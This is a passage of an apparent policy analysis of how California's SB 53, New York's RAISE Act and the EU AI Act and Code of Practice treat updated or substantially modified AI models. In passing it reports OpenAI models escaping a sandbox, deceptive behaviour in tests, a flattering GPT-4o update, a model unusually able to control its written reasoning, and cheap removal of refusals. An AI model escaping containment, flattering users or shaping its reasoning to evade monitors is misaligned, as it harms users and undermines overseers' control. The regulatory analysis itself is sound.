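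If that inference is right, people used a new or heavily modified frontier model for seven days before Google published a report on it, when SB 53 was already in force. Whether this would have violated the transparency rule depends partly on how Google's own policy defined a substantial modification. Even with a clear definition, outsiders couldn't apply it without knowing which model they were using.

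### New York's RAISE Act

New York has adopted almost the same rule. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, an amended version that closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

New York's amended RAISE Act uses the 10²⁶ threshold and requires a transparency report for a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Companies that only build applications on somebody else's model are not frontier developers. New York also lets developers define "substantially modified" in their own policies, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely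 with California*.

New York's RAISE Act will require developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A more important difference for model updates is that New York will have an office in its Department of Financial Services that can adopt rules to implement the act, as IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* describes. The office could perhaps use that power to define "substantially modified". SB 53 gives no California agency a comparable general power, so California would probably need another act of the legislature to define the term.

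### Proposals for stricter rules

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but on 21 August 2026, a month after disclosing the Hugging Face attack, it asked California to strengthen the law. It wanted the state to require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to meet stronger cybersecurity standards throughout development (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

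The request addressed a gap in SB 53, which did not require OpenAI to report the attack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes deceptive behaviour in tests designed to provoke it. Continuous monitoring would also avoid some arguments about updates, because a developer would have to monitor each version during training, before anyone had decided whether it was an update or a new model. But it wouldn't settle which versions need a public report.

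Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the added costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he accepted that the law's protections might be necessary. A year earlier, OpenAI had made a similar argument against state rules, warning that young companies couldn't absorb the cost of compliance. Gallagher reports that the White House's recommendations of 20 March 2026 called for federal law to override state AI laws but didn't propose federal requirements for safety policies.

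In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed federal legislation that would go much further. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026).

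Legislators would have to define "much stronger" for the waiting period to work. A developer would use the model internally first, when it may not have a public version number. Suppose the law set the threshold at 14 points on the Epoch index, a year of progress at the recent rate. An update with a gain as large as GPT-6.2 Astra's would fall well short of the threshold, but three such updates in a row would add 15 points. As with the companies' own triggers, the law would therefore have to measure the gain from the last model that had gone through a waiting period, not from the immediate predecessor.

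## "Substantial modification" of high-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act defines "substantial modification" in the law, while California lets each developer decide when a model counts as "substantially modified". The EU term applies to high-risk AI systems, such as hiring tools and medical devices, not to general-purpose models like GPT or Gemini, which have separate rules based on a compute threshold and a Code of Practice.

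A system is high-risk mainly because of its use. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software and AI for robot-assisted surgery as examples. One annex to the Act lists sensitive uses, including employment, education and law enforcement. Another lists EU product-safety laws, such as the one on medical devices. AI that is a product covered by these laws, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if they require an outside body to assess the product.

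A general-purpose model can still end up inside a high-risk system. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a company that licenses a chatbot system, gives it a job description and a batch of CVs, and gets back a ranked shortlist. The company hasn't changed any weights, but it has given the system a high-risk purpose, so under Article 25 it becomes the system's "provider", the party legally responsible for assessing it. The company's status is less clear if it buys the chatbot as a general assistant and its HR staff start using it to compare candidates.

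### The three parts of the definition

Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, quotes the definition from Article 3(23). A change is a substantial modification if it meets three conditions:

- It happens after the system has gone on sale or into use.
- The provider did not foresee or plan it in the first conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements before release.
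- It affects the system's compliance with those requirements, or it alters the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

Developers often test updates on real users, which makes the first condition harder to apply. Suppose a vendor sends some live job applications to a new version of its hiring tool and the rest to the old one. Schnurr points out that this could count either as research on the new version or as use of a modified system. The Act exempts research before release, but not tests in real-world conditions. For high-risk systems, separate rules allow such tests but require a test plan, registration, official oversight and the consent of the people involved. Calling a release "experimental", as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, would not satisfy these rules.

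The second condition makes the first conformity assessment the baseline for judging later changes. The definition does not include the size of a change, so a small unforeseen change may count as a substantial modification even though a large one the provider planned may not.

The first of the third condition's two alternatives concerns the requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The system does not have to become more capable to meet the condition. A retailer that stopped having recruiters review the tool's rejections might therefore modify the system substantially without touching the software. Google DeepMind's rule for updated models, by contrast, makes some gain in capability a precondition.

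The Act is less clear about how strong the effect on compliance must be. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, covers any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. Under Article 3(23), the change must actually affect compliance. A provider in a hurry would therefore rely on Article 3(23) to avoid some reassessments that a cautious provider would carry out under the recital.

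The other alternative is a change in the system's intended purpose, meaning the use the provider specifies, including its context and conditions. If the provider describes that purpose narrowly, more changes will fall outside it. Ferrario asks what ChatGPT's intended purpose would be, and lists answering questions, automating work and offering comfort on a bad day as possibilities.

### A new system and possibly a new provider

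Recital 128 describes a substantially modified system as "a new AI system", and Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment for it. The Act therefore links whether an update is new to whether it needs testing, which developers usually treat as separate questions. Neither Article 3(23) nor Article 43(4) requires the provider to publish its test results.

The provider of a hiring tool carries out its own assessment. Among the sensitive uses listed in the Act, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessment bodies, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July. The provider of a hiring tool therefore decides whether its own update is substantial and, if so, whether the updated tool complies. AI companies apply their safety policies in a similar way, except that here a public authority can later disagree. This is usually a national authority,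 but the EU's AI Office takes over in most sectors if the same company or group of companies made both the system and its underlying general-purpose model.

A customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes the provider of the modified version and takes on responsibility for it. The original provider must then supply the necessary information and reasonable technical access, and the July amendment added fines for failing to do so. But Schnurr notes that the Act doesn't appear to require the customer to report the change, so the original provider might not know that it has to help.

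A provider can also avoid these duties by classifying its system as not high-risk. The Act allows this if the system has a listed use but poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only does preparatory work. The provider must document its reasoning and register the system, and an authority can overrule the classification. Until one does, no update to the system can legally be a substantial modification.

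### The Blue Guide and partial retesting

The concept of substantial modification comes from EU product law. If a workshop fits a much faster motor to a saw, the guard that passed the original safety test may no longer be adequate. According to Schnurr's summary, the 2022 edition of the Commission's "Blue Guide" to product rules treats a modified product as new if three conditions are met. The change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the first risk assessment did not foresee. It must also create a different hazard or raise the level of risk. Finally, someone must supply the modified product or put it into use.

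The AI Act's definition doesn't mention greater risk. An unplanned update that made a hiring tool more accurate and no more dangerous would probably not create a new product under the Blue Guide, but it might count as a substantial modification under Article 3(23) because it "affects" compliance with the accuracy requirement. Authorities may well apply the Blue Guide's risk condition to the Act anyway, since Recital 128 presents "substantial modification" as the term already used for other products. Providers can't be sure of this, because the Blue Guide isn't binding.

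Under the guide, a provider doing a new assessment need not repeat tests or write new documentation for aspects that the modification does not affect. Google used similar reasoning in May 2025 when it reran only part of its dangerous-capability tests on an updated Gemini 2.5 Pro.

This rule is harder to apply to AI than to a saw, because a mechanic can usually tell which parts a new motor affects, while the effects of retraining are harder to predict. For example, training on school mathematics has weakened models' refusals. A provider that retrains a language model therefore needs to run at least a quick test of each aspect before claiming it is unaffected. The rule is easier to apply when the change is outside the weights, such as a change to how a tool displays its scores.

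Under the Blue Guide, software updates can count as maintenance if they don't affect compliance. For the hiring tool in Schnurr's paper, the main difficulty is deciding whether an ordinary update meets that condition.

### A hiring tool and its updates

A retailer buys a system that screens job applications. The vendor has assessed it only for ranking candidates for entry-level retail jobs against a defined set of skills. Later, the retailer's personnel department reconfigures it to evaluate existing staff for promotion and feeds it attendance records and performance reviews. The department also adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos and recommends who would fit the job.

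This is probably a substantial modification, provided the first assessment didn't anticipate it. Promotion is a separate high-risk use, the system uses a new kind of data, and the video feature brings new risks. The retailer would then become the provider and would itself have to assess the system. Schnurr then varies the example, and the answers become less certain.

**Extending the tool to every job.** The retailer adds no data or features but uses the tool to fill all its vacancies, including management posts. Whether this is a substantial modification depends on how the vendor described the tool's purpose. "Entry-level retail roles" would seem to exclude managers, while "recruitment" would include them. Schnurr thinks a move from one listed high-risk use to another is substantial, but finds the law ambiguous when a purpose expands within a single listed use.

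**Retraining on fresh data.** The personnel department regularly retrains the model on the last twelve months of applications. The data are of the same kind as before, but performance may shift slightly between demographic groups. The first thing to check is whether the vendor planned for retraining and set limits. Suppose the tool shortlisted 30% of men and 27% of women before retraining, and 31% and 22% after. If the vendor's assessment allowed a gap of up to five percentage points, the new gap of nine is outside the plan. If the assessment set no limit, someone has to judge whether the wider gap affects compliance, because the Act sets no numerical threshold.

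The department lowers the shortlist cut-off and changes the scoring weights, using settings that the vendor provides. No code or training data changes. The retailer can argue that the vendor foresaw the change because it built the control, but the vendor may not have assessed the system at every setting. A lower cut-off should wrongly exclude fewer people, yet it can also alter the balance between groups, and a recruiter who receives 300 names instead of 50 will probably check each one less carefully. Whether the change is a substantial modification depends on which range of settings the vendor assessed. If the retailer went outside that range and compliance suffered, it might have become the system's legal provider.

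**Swapping the underlying model.** The vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer version, and the accuracy of the tool's predictions changes significantly. The vendor remains responsible, and the main question is whether its first assessment anticipated the swap. The vendor could have written that it would adopt newer models, but it couldn't have tested a model that didn't exist yet. It would have a better case if it had committed in advance to specific tests and minimum scores for any replacement. SplxAI's tests of GPT-4.1 suggest that a newer model isn't necessarily a safe replacement. If the vendor accesses the model through an alias, it may not control when the swap happens.

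If the newer model's developer has published a full system card, it would help the vendor, but it wouldn't settle whether the hiring tool still treats applicants fairly, because the developer did not test the tool.

### Changes planned in advance

The Act exempts planned changes in two ways. The definition of substantial modification covers only changes that the provider did not foresee or plan. Article 43(4) also exempts changes to systems that continue to learn after release, if the provider determined the changes to the system and its performance in advance, assessed them and recorded them in the technical documentation. Schnurr adds that the changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment. Retraining the hiring tool every year could fit this second exemption, but replacing its language model is hard to describe as continued learning, so the vendor would have to rely on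 the general definition.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a similar mechanism for medical AI, the predetermined change control plan. According to *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026), the plan lists the kinds of change the developer expects to make and includes an "algorithm change protocol", which sets out the methods and controls that will keep the product safe and effective through those changes. The FDA combines the plan with quality controls and continuing checks on how the product performs in real use.

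For software that predicts complications after surgery, the first part of a plan might let the developer recalibrate the model on newer patients but not add a new type of scan. The second part might require a test on patients whose records the developer kept out of training, a minimum accuracy for each age group, and a way to restore the old version. The second part probably does more to protect patients, because even a permitted change can go wrong.

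A loosely written plan can let too many changes go ahead without a new assessment. In a hypothetical case where the plan's only limit is that overall accuracy must not fall below 90%, the developer could retrain the model without a new assessment as long as it met that limit.

| | Patients under 75 (80% of cases) | Patients 75 and over (20% of cases) | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the update | 95% | 80% | 92% |
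| Accuracy after the update | 97% | 72% | 92% |

The update complies with the plan, although the error rate for older patients has risen from 20% to 28%. A separate limit for each age group would have caught this increase.

Providers have a commercial reason to write broad plans. Schnurr calls the scope of the first assessment a strategic choice because it determines who has to carry out later ones. A vendor that assesses many settings and uses at the start does more work but protects its customers from accidentally becoming providers. A broad assessment is good for customers as long as the vendor has actually tested what it covers.

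Ferrario doubts that any provider could anticipate and analyse every permissible change, especially to systems built on generative AI. This seems right, and it is a reason to plan by result as well as by type of change, because a provider can specify the tests that each future version of a model must pass without listing every version in advance.

### Updates that cause trouble within the plan

Even a careful plan covers only one system. Schnurr describes a hospital where four AI systems from different vendors pass information along. The first estimates each patient's risk before surgery. The second uses this estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and the third uses it to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward. The fourth manages beds and discharges, partly using the third system's output.

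The first vendor recalibrates its model on more recent patients, as its plan allows, and the model becomes more accurate for the elderly. But a "high-risk" score now refers to a somewhat different group of patients. The second and third systems may be receiving scores outside the range on which their vendors validated them, so the ward alarms could get worse even though nobody has changed the alarm system. The update alone probably isn't a substantial modification of any of the four systems. As in OpenAI's account of the flattering GPT-4o update, the problem comes from the combination. OpenAI could test the whole combination, but the Act doesn't make clear which of the hospital's vendors, if any, should do so.

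A permitted update can also confuse the people who use a system. Ferrario and Hatherley call this "update opacity", which means that even an expert can't tell why the new version gives a different answer to the same input. Their hypothetical example is a tool that helps emergency doctors decide whether to treat a stroke patient on site, transfer the patient to a specialist centre, or wait and reassess. After doctors have spent eight months learning when to trust the tool, new firmware on the hospital's scanners alters the images slightly, so the vendor retrains the tool. Its overall accuracy improves a little and it stays within its assessed limits, but it recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients, and its recommendations in borderline cases flip more often.

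Announcing every update would bury the important ones, so Ferrario and Hatherley propose a threshold for telling users:

disclose the update if Δ(m₀, mₜ) > ε

Here m₀ is the set of measurements taken when the system went into use, mₜ is the same set after the update, Δ is the distance between them, and ε is a limit chosen for that setting. In the simplest version, Δ is the sum of the absolute changes in the measurements. If accuracy rises by one percentage point, false alarms fall by one and transfers of patients over 75 rise by seven, the total is nine. With a limit of five, the vendor would have to tell the doctors, ideally through a short notice inside the tool. But if the vendor had not measured transfers by age, the total would be two and no notice would be required. The rule can therefore miss important changes that are not measured, and the provider largely chooses what to measure.

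The choice of baseline also causes needless notices. Once a system has drifted past the limit, every later update triggers one, even if it changes almost nothing, and users will start to ignore them. It would be better to compare each update with the last version users were told about, which would still catch a series of small changes.

The proposal addresses a gap in accountability. Suppose a junior doctor relies on the stroke tool four days after the update and keeps a patient who should have been sent to the specialist centre. The vendor can show that the tool stayed within its limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when the tool arrived, but neither can show that the doctor knew the tool had changed. Nobody has tested whether notices of this kind lead to better decisions.

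### Whether an updated system is still the same system

Ferrario argues that the Act depends on an unstated theory of identity. When a provider decides that an update is not substantial, it implicitly claims that the system is still the same one. Philosophers have long argued about such claims, for example over whether a ship is still the same ship after all its planks have been replaced one by one.

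Drawing on earlier philosophical work on human-made objects, Ferrario argues that an AI system remains the same over time if three things stay the same: its technical function, the standards that define working properly in its setting, and the level at which it meets them. The Act roughly covers the first two through the intended purpose and the conformity assessment, but it lacks a clear way to combine separate measurements into an overall level.

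One of Ferrario's examples is a tool that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains it overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints and changes how it explains its decisions. Hospital engineers make further changes on their own. The provider insists that the system is the same because its accuracy is stable, but many doctors disagree. Under Ferrario's test, the new constraints and explanations changed the standards, so the original system no longer exists unless the provider had planned for these changes. Like the Act, the test treats stable accuracy as insufficient.

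The critique is most useful on the question of whether two systems in use at the same time are the same, which the Act largely doesn't address. In the example, the provider has sold the tool to twelve healthcare institutions. If each one retrains its copy on local patients, the copies will diverge. When one of them harms someone, an authority has to decide whether the other eleven need the same repair, and the Act contains no test for this. Some product laws have one. The EU's medical device rules, for instance, let a manufacturer use clinical data from an equivalent device. But systems outside those laws, such as hiring tools, have no such test, and even the medical one applies to whole products, not the AI inside them.

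Ferrario's remedy is less convincing. It would combine accuracy, safety, fairness and other measures into a few overall levels, and a provider would consider a new assessment when its system moved from one level to another. This would prevent small fluctuations from causing constant reassessment. But it would also let strength in one area make up for weakness in another, and Ferrario accepts that a temporary decline in one measure could be tolerable if the others stay high. The Act's requirements don't allow that trade-off, so a hiring tool can't make up for unfair treatment of one group by being more secure. Read literally, the test would also, oddly, treat a system as a different one if it improved enough to reach a higher level.

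Ferrario also warns that vague terms give providers room to avoid reassessment, which is expensive and can disrupt their business.

### Postponed dates and missing guidelines

The main duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The July amendment moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* attributes the delay mainly to the lack of finished technical standards, without which companies could not easily show that they complied.

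The Act also exempts high-risk systems released before the relevant date unless they later undergo "significant changes in their designs", though systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A hiring tool that goes on sale on 1 December 2027 could therefore stay on the market indefinitely without a conformity assessment if its design does not change significantly, while an identical tool released a day later would need one.

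This creates a second trigger for updates, with different wording. An older system has no initial conformity assessment to serve as a baseline, so the test is whether its design has changed significantly, regardless of what the provider had planned. It isn't clear whether retraining on new data changes a system's design. Vendors will have a reason to describe their updates as minor, and some may delay real improvements, because a significant design change would subject them to the full set of duties.

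The European Commission has promised guidelines on substantial modification, but none were publicly known by early December 2026. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), published in May, instead cover which systems count as high-risk. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026), in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, note that the draft came more than three months after its original deadline and that guidance on compliance is to follow.

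Schnurr recommends that the guidelines list changes that do and don't count, as existing EU guidance on medical software does. The guidelines could also follow the example of a draft guide to the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products that defines substantial modification in nearly the same way. Under the draft guide, the test is whether a software update gives attackers a new way in or makes a known risk more likely. The guide also explains examples of updates that do and don't count.

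Schnurr also wants routine updates to generally stay outside the rule, so that providers aren't afraid to improve their systems. The Centre on Regulation in Europe, which published the paper, lists Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft among the members that supported or contributed to the project, and such companies would benefit from fewer reassessments. But Schnurr also suggests periodically checking whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial modification. The Act could already support such a check, since it measures changes against the first assessment, not the previous version. However, the definition refers to "a change" in the singular, which a provider could use to justify judging each update alone.

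The July amendment sets a deadline of 2 September 2027 for related guidance, in which the Commission must explain how providers should plan their monitoring of systems in use. Many providers would discover through this monitoring that an update had gone wrong. Duties for providers of hiring tools begin three months after the deadline.

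## The EU rules for general-purpose models: a compute threshold and a duty to update reports

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, while those for hiring tools do not apply yet. The European Commission has been able to enforce the general-purpose duties since 2 August 2026. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which models and companies these duties cover. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

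The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate language, images or video. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, carries "systemic risk", meaning it is capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The provider of such a model must test it, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents.

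A provider can contest this by arguing that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones. OpenAI made a similar argument to a journalist when it called GPT-4.1 "not a frontier model". Under the Act, a provider has to make the argument to the Commission, with evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides.

### When another company's changes make it a provider

Many businesses fine-tune a model that somebody else built. The Commission considers such a business the provider of the modified model only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, it asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For an original model that took 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is:

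5 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3 ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations

Developers often keep the original model's training compute secret. If the modifying company can't be expected to know it and can't estimate it, the Commission uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead.

| What the modifying company knows | Threshold for becoming a provider |
|---|---|
| The original took 5 × 10²⁵ operations | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Original figure unknown, model has systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
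| Original figure unknown, other general-purpose model | 3.3 × 10²² |

The substitute threshold can be much stricter than the real one. Suppose a company uses 6 × 10²⁴ operations to modify the model in the example. That is 12% of the original compute, so the company would not become a provider if it knew that total. But if the developer keeps the total secret and the company cannot estimate it, the company exceeds the substitute threshold and takes on a provider's legal duties.

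The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a large model takes more compute than training a small one on the same amount of data. A fixed threshold would have caught minor changes to large models and missed major changes to small ones. The Commission also argues that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how a modification above the threshold will change the risk, so somebody else has to assess that risk.

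A company whose modification crosses the threshold only has to document that modification and the data used for it, unless the original model carries systemic risk. In that case, the company must also notify the European Commission and take on the full set of safety duties. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently use enough compute to qualify, and its *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional.

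Compute is a poor guide to changes in behaviour, since training on a few thousand bad examples can alter a model's character. Take a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters and 6,000 training examples of 500 tokens each, or three million tokens in all. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, the fine-tuning takes:

6 × 10¹² × (3 × 10⁶) = 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations

This is about a millionth of the 1.7 × 10²⁵ threshold. Someone could remove the refusals from a downloadable model with similarly little effort. Under the guidelines, that could still count as a significant change in systemic risk, because the compute figure is only indicative and the Commission says each case needs its own assessment. The FAQ, however, presents the one-third figure as the test itself, so a company that relied on it would conclude that it had no duties as a provider.

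The guidelines also don't specify whether to add up the compute used in successive modifications. Two modifications of 10²⁵ operations each would exceed the threshold in the example only if they were counted together.

### The original developer's later training

Law firms' summaries disagree on whether the one-third threshold also applies to the company that built the model. Some may be based on the Commission's April 2025 consultation draft (copy at Open Future, 2025). Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final versions, concludes that the threshold applies only to other companies.

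The final text supports Orrick's interpretation. According to the European Commission, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of its large pre-training run, the initial training that builds its general abilities. Any later development by the provider or on its behalf, before or after release, belongs to the same lifecycle "rather than giving rise to new models". The Commission sets no limit on how much compute this later training may use.

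If OpenAI trained a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations and later spent another 3 × 10²⁵ on training it further, the result would legally be the same model, but a customer who did the same further training on a copy of the weights would become a provider. The difference makes sense because the original developer is already responsible for the model's risks, whereas a customer has no such duties until it crosses the threshold.

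It isn't always clear who has modified a model. Many businesses fine-tune models through the developer's API without ever holding the weights. The Commission says control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding who made the modification, which suggests some of this fine-tuning could count as the developer's own.

Version numbers have no legal effect under the lifecycle rule. The EU would treat Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro as a single model if they came from one pre-training run, and as separate models if each had its own large run. Outsiders often can't tell whether two versions share a run.

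The rule may also have an unintended effect on deadlines. Providers of models that reached the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission applies this extension throughout a model's lifecycle. Read literally, the extension covers a version released in 2026 if its developer trained it from an older model's pre-training run. A developer with a heavily updated old model could therefore have fewer immediate duties than a competitor that started a new pre-training run.

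The Commission expects the original developer to assess and reduce systemic risk continuously, with more thorough work at regular intervals and before key decisions. After an update, the developer has to ask whether its stated reasons for considering the model safe enough still hold. That is usually a more useful question than whether the update created a new model.

### Lighter tests at set trigger points

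The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) turns this general duty into specific steps. The Code is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as a straightforward way to show compliance. Its safety and security chapter applies to models with systemic risk.

Companies that sign the Code write a safety framework. For each model, they also write a risk report, called a Model Report, for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. METR's list of assumptions about GPT-5 shows what such conditions might look like.

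Under Measure 1.2, signatories run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points throughout a model's life. They can base these points on time, training compute, stage of development, user access, computing time per answer or affordances, but must describe and justify their choices in their frameworks. For example, a developer might test after every month of post-training and before giving the model a new tool.

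The lighter tests, monitoring after release and information about serious incidents can lead to a full assessment, in which the developer identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer adds safeguards and starts again. A full assessment is compulsory before a model first goes on the market and in the circumstances described in Measure 7.6. The developer can reuse any earlier work that is still appropriate.

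OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework makes lighter tests of updated models optional. This could still comply with the Code if the release of an update isn't one of OpenAI's trigger points, but OpenAI would need to have defined suitable trigger points elsewhere.

### When the Model Report needs an update

Measure 7.6 requires an updated report if the signatory has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". Samwald and colleagues give five examples of such grounds:

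- One of the conditions named in the report has come about.
- The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially or will do so, for example through post-training, new tools or more computing time.
- The way people use the model, or the systems it is part of, has changed materially.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- New evidence suggests that the old assessment was materially wrong, for example because testing methods have improved.

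This trigger is much broader than Google DeepMind's rule, which requires some gain in capability. It could cover adding a terminal, as in ChatGPT agent, or giving a model more computing time, as in GPT-5 Pro. It could also apply when the developer has changed nothing. For example, a new benchmark showed that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling its written reasoning.

A material change that only makes the model safer probably doesn't require a report update, since it wouldn't undermine the case for accepting the risks. But the developer has to know that the change made the model safer, which normally takes some testing.

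The flattering version of GPT-4o is a harder case. Its propensities clearly changed, and the Code lists public mental health among the subjects signatories should consider when looking for systemic risks. But a systemic risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a fairly weak model can flatter people too. OpenAI could therefore have argued that the update did not affect its Model Report.

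Under the Code's strictest rule on updates, a developer that deliberately makes a change requiring a new report must finish the full assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. It can't, for example, give a dangerous model a powerful new tool and assess the combination a few weeks later. When a new report is needed for another reason, such as an incident, the developer has a "reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the problem.

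### The six-month rule

Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, even if none of the events above has happened. There are three exceptions:

- The model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report.
- The company will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an already assessed model for every systemic risk that the company has identified.

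The exception for unchanged models doesn't contain the word "materially", so a developer could make five small updates, decide correctly that none was material, and still owe a report on their combined effect. This helps protect against gradual drift even if the developer doesn't notice that a threshold has passed.

However, it protects only against drift in a company's best models, which may never include a cheap model that millions of people use. Companies that release often could also repeatedly use the exception for an upcoming model, although each more capable release would normally require its own report or an update to an existing one.

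### Deadlines and permitted delays

Measure 7.7 governs when the AI Office gets the documents. It receives them without redactions, except where national security law requires some.

| Situation | When the work must be finished | When the AI Office gets access |
|---|---|---|
| A new model goes on the market | Before release | By the time of release |
| A deliberate change requires a new report | Before the change goes live | Within five business days of the company confirming the update |
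| An incident or new evidence undermines the report | Within a reasonable time | Within five business days of confirmation |
| One of the company's most capable models changes, without any of these grounds | At least every six months | Within five business days of confirmation |

A company can send a report or an update up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. It must first send an interim version without delay that gives its reasons for going ahead and describes any material changes to the wider risks. Only the delivery to the AI Office can be late, so the company still has to complete the assessment on time.

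Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, before the Code existed, illustrates how these rules would apply. The "experimental" label would not have exempted the release, because the Act covers free releases as well as paid ones if they are part of a commercial activity. Google published its first model card 16 business days after the release, one day beyond the longest permitted delay. It might still have complied by privately sending the AI Office a complete report.

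### The "similarly safe or safer" exemption

Appendix 2 of the Code lets a developer do less for a model that is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed. The developer compares the two models separately for each systemic risk, so a model may qualify on biological risk but not on cyberattacks.

The developer first needs a "safe reference model". This model must either have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 or have passed a full assessment, with a report sent to the AI Office. The developer must also know enough about the model and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The Code assumes that a developer knows enough about a model it built itself.

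An older model can therefore qualify as a baseline without ever having had the kind of assessment the Code requires. This was probably unavoidable at the start, but such a model remains a weak baseline for as long as developers compare new models with it.

The new model must then meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the harm could come about.
- On relevant lightweight benchmarks, the new model's scores are all equal to or below the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard a minor gain that doesn't materially increase the risk.
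- The developer knows of no difference in design, capabilities, propensities, affordances or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other grounds to think the risk has grown.

The developer must also leave a safety margin for measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge. If the model later stops qualifying as a reference model, the developer has six months to find another or to complete the work it skipped.

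If a model qualifies as similarly safe for a given risk, it does not need an independent external evaluation for that risk, and its developer does not have to give outside evaluators continuing access for it. If the model qualifies for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates. The developer does not have to publish a summary of the Model Report for a similarly safe model, but it must still write the report and justify the exemption in it.

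Appendix 2 can be read as barring developers from using an exempted model as the reference for exempting the next one, because an exempted model may not have undergone the full assessment. Without this restriction, each release could be slightly more capable than the last and still qualify for the exemption. The Code doesn't state the restriction explicitly, so it would help if the AI Office confirmed it.

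### A release like GPT-4.1

Suppose a signatory released a model like GPT-4.1 today. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.1's training compute, so assume the new model is above the systemic-risk threshold and came from its own pre-training run. The developer has to choose a reference model, and the result depends heavily on which one it chooses.

| Condition | Compared with a model like GPT-4o | Compared with a model like o3 |
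|---|---|---|
| No materially different route to harm | Doubtful, since it can power more capable agents | Probably met |
| No higher scores on relevant benchmarks | Probably not met for cyberattacks, given the large gain in coding | Probably met, if the developer runs the tests |
| No known difference that materially raises the risk | Doubtful, for the same reasons | Arguable, because it resists jailbreaks less well |

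The comparison with o3 favors the developer most, but OpenAI could not have used it when it released GPT-4.1, because it had not yet released o3. To rely on that comparison, a developer would first have to finish assessing the stronger model and send its report to the AI Office.

The weaker resistance to jailbreaks wouldn't necessarily rule out the exemption, because o3 itself was below OpenAI's "High" threshold. If the stronger model had been above the threshold, the developer would find it much harder to explain why weaker refusals didn't matter.

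With a suitable reference model, the release would probably qualify. The developer could skip the external evaluation and the public summary, as long as it ran the benchmarks and explained its reasoning to the AI Office. This would be a clear improvement on April 2025, but customers might learn no more than they did then.

If the new model instead came from GPT-4o's pre-training run, the EU would treat it as a later version of GPT-4o. The developer would have to decide whether the better coding and longer input limit undermined the existing report. A coding gain as large as GPT-4.1's would probably be material, at least to the risk of cyberattacks.

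### Where the Code is weak

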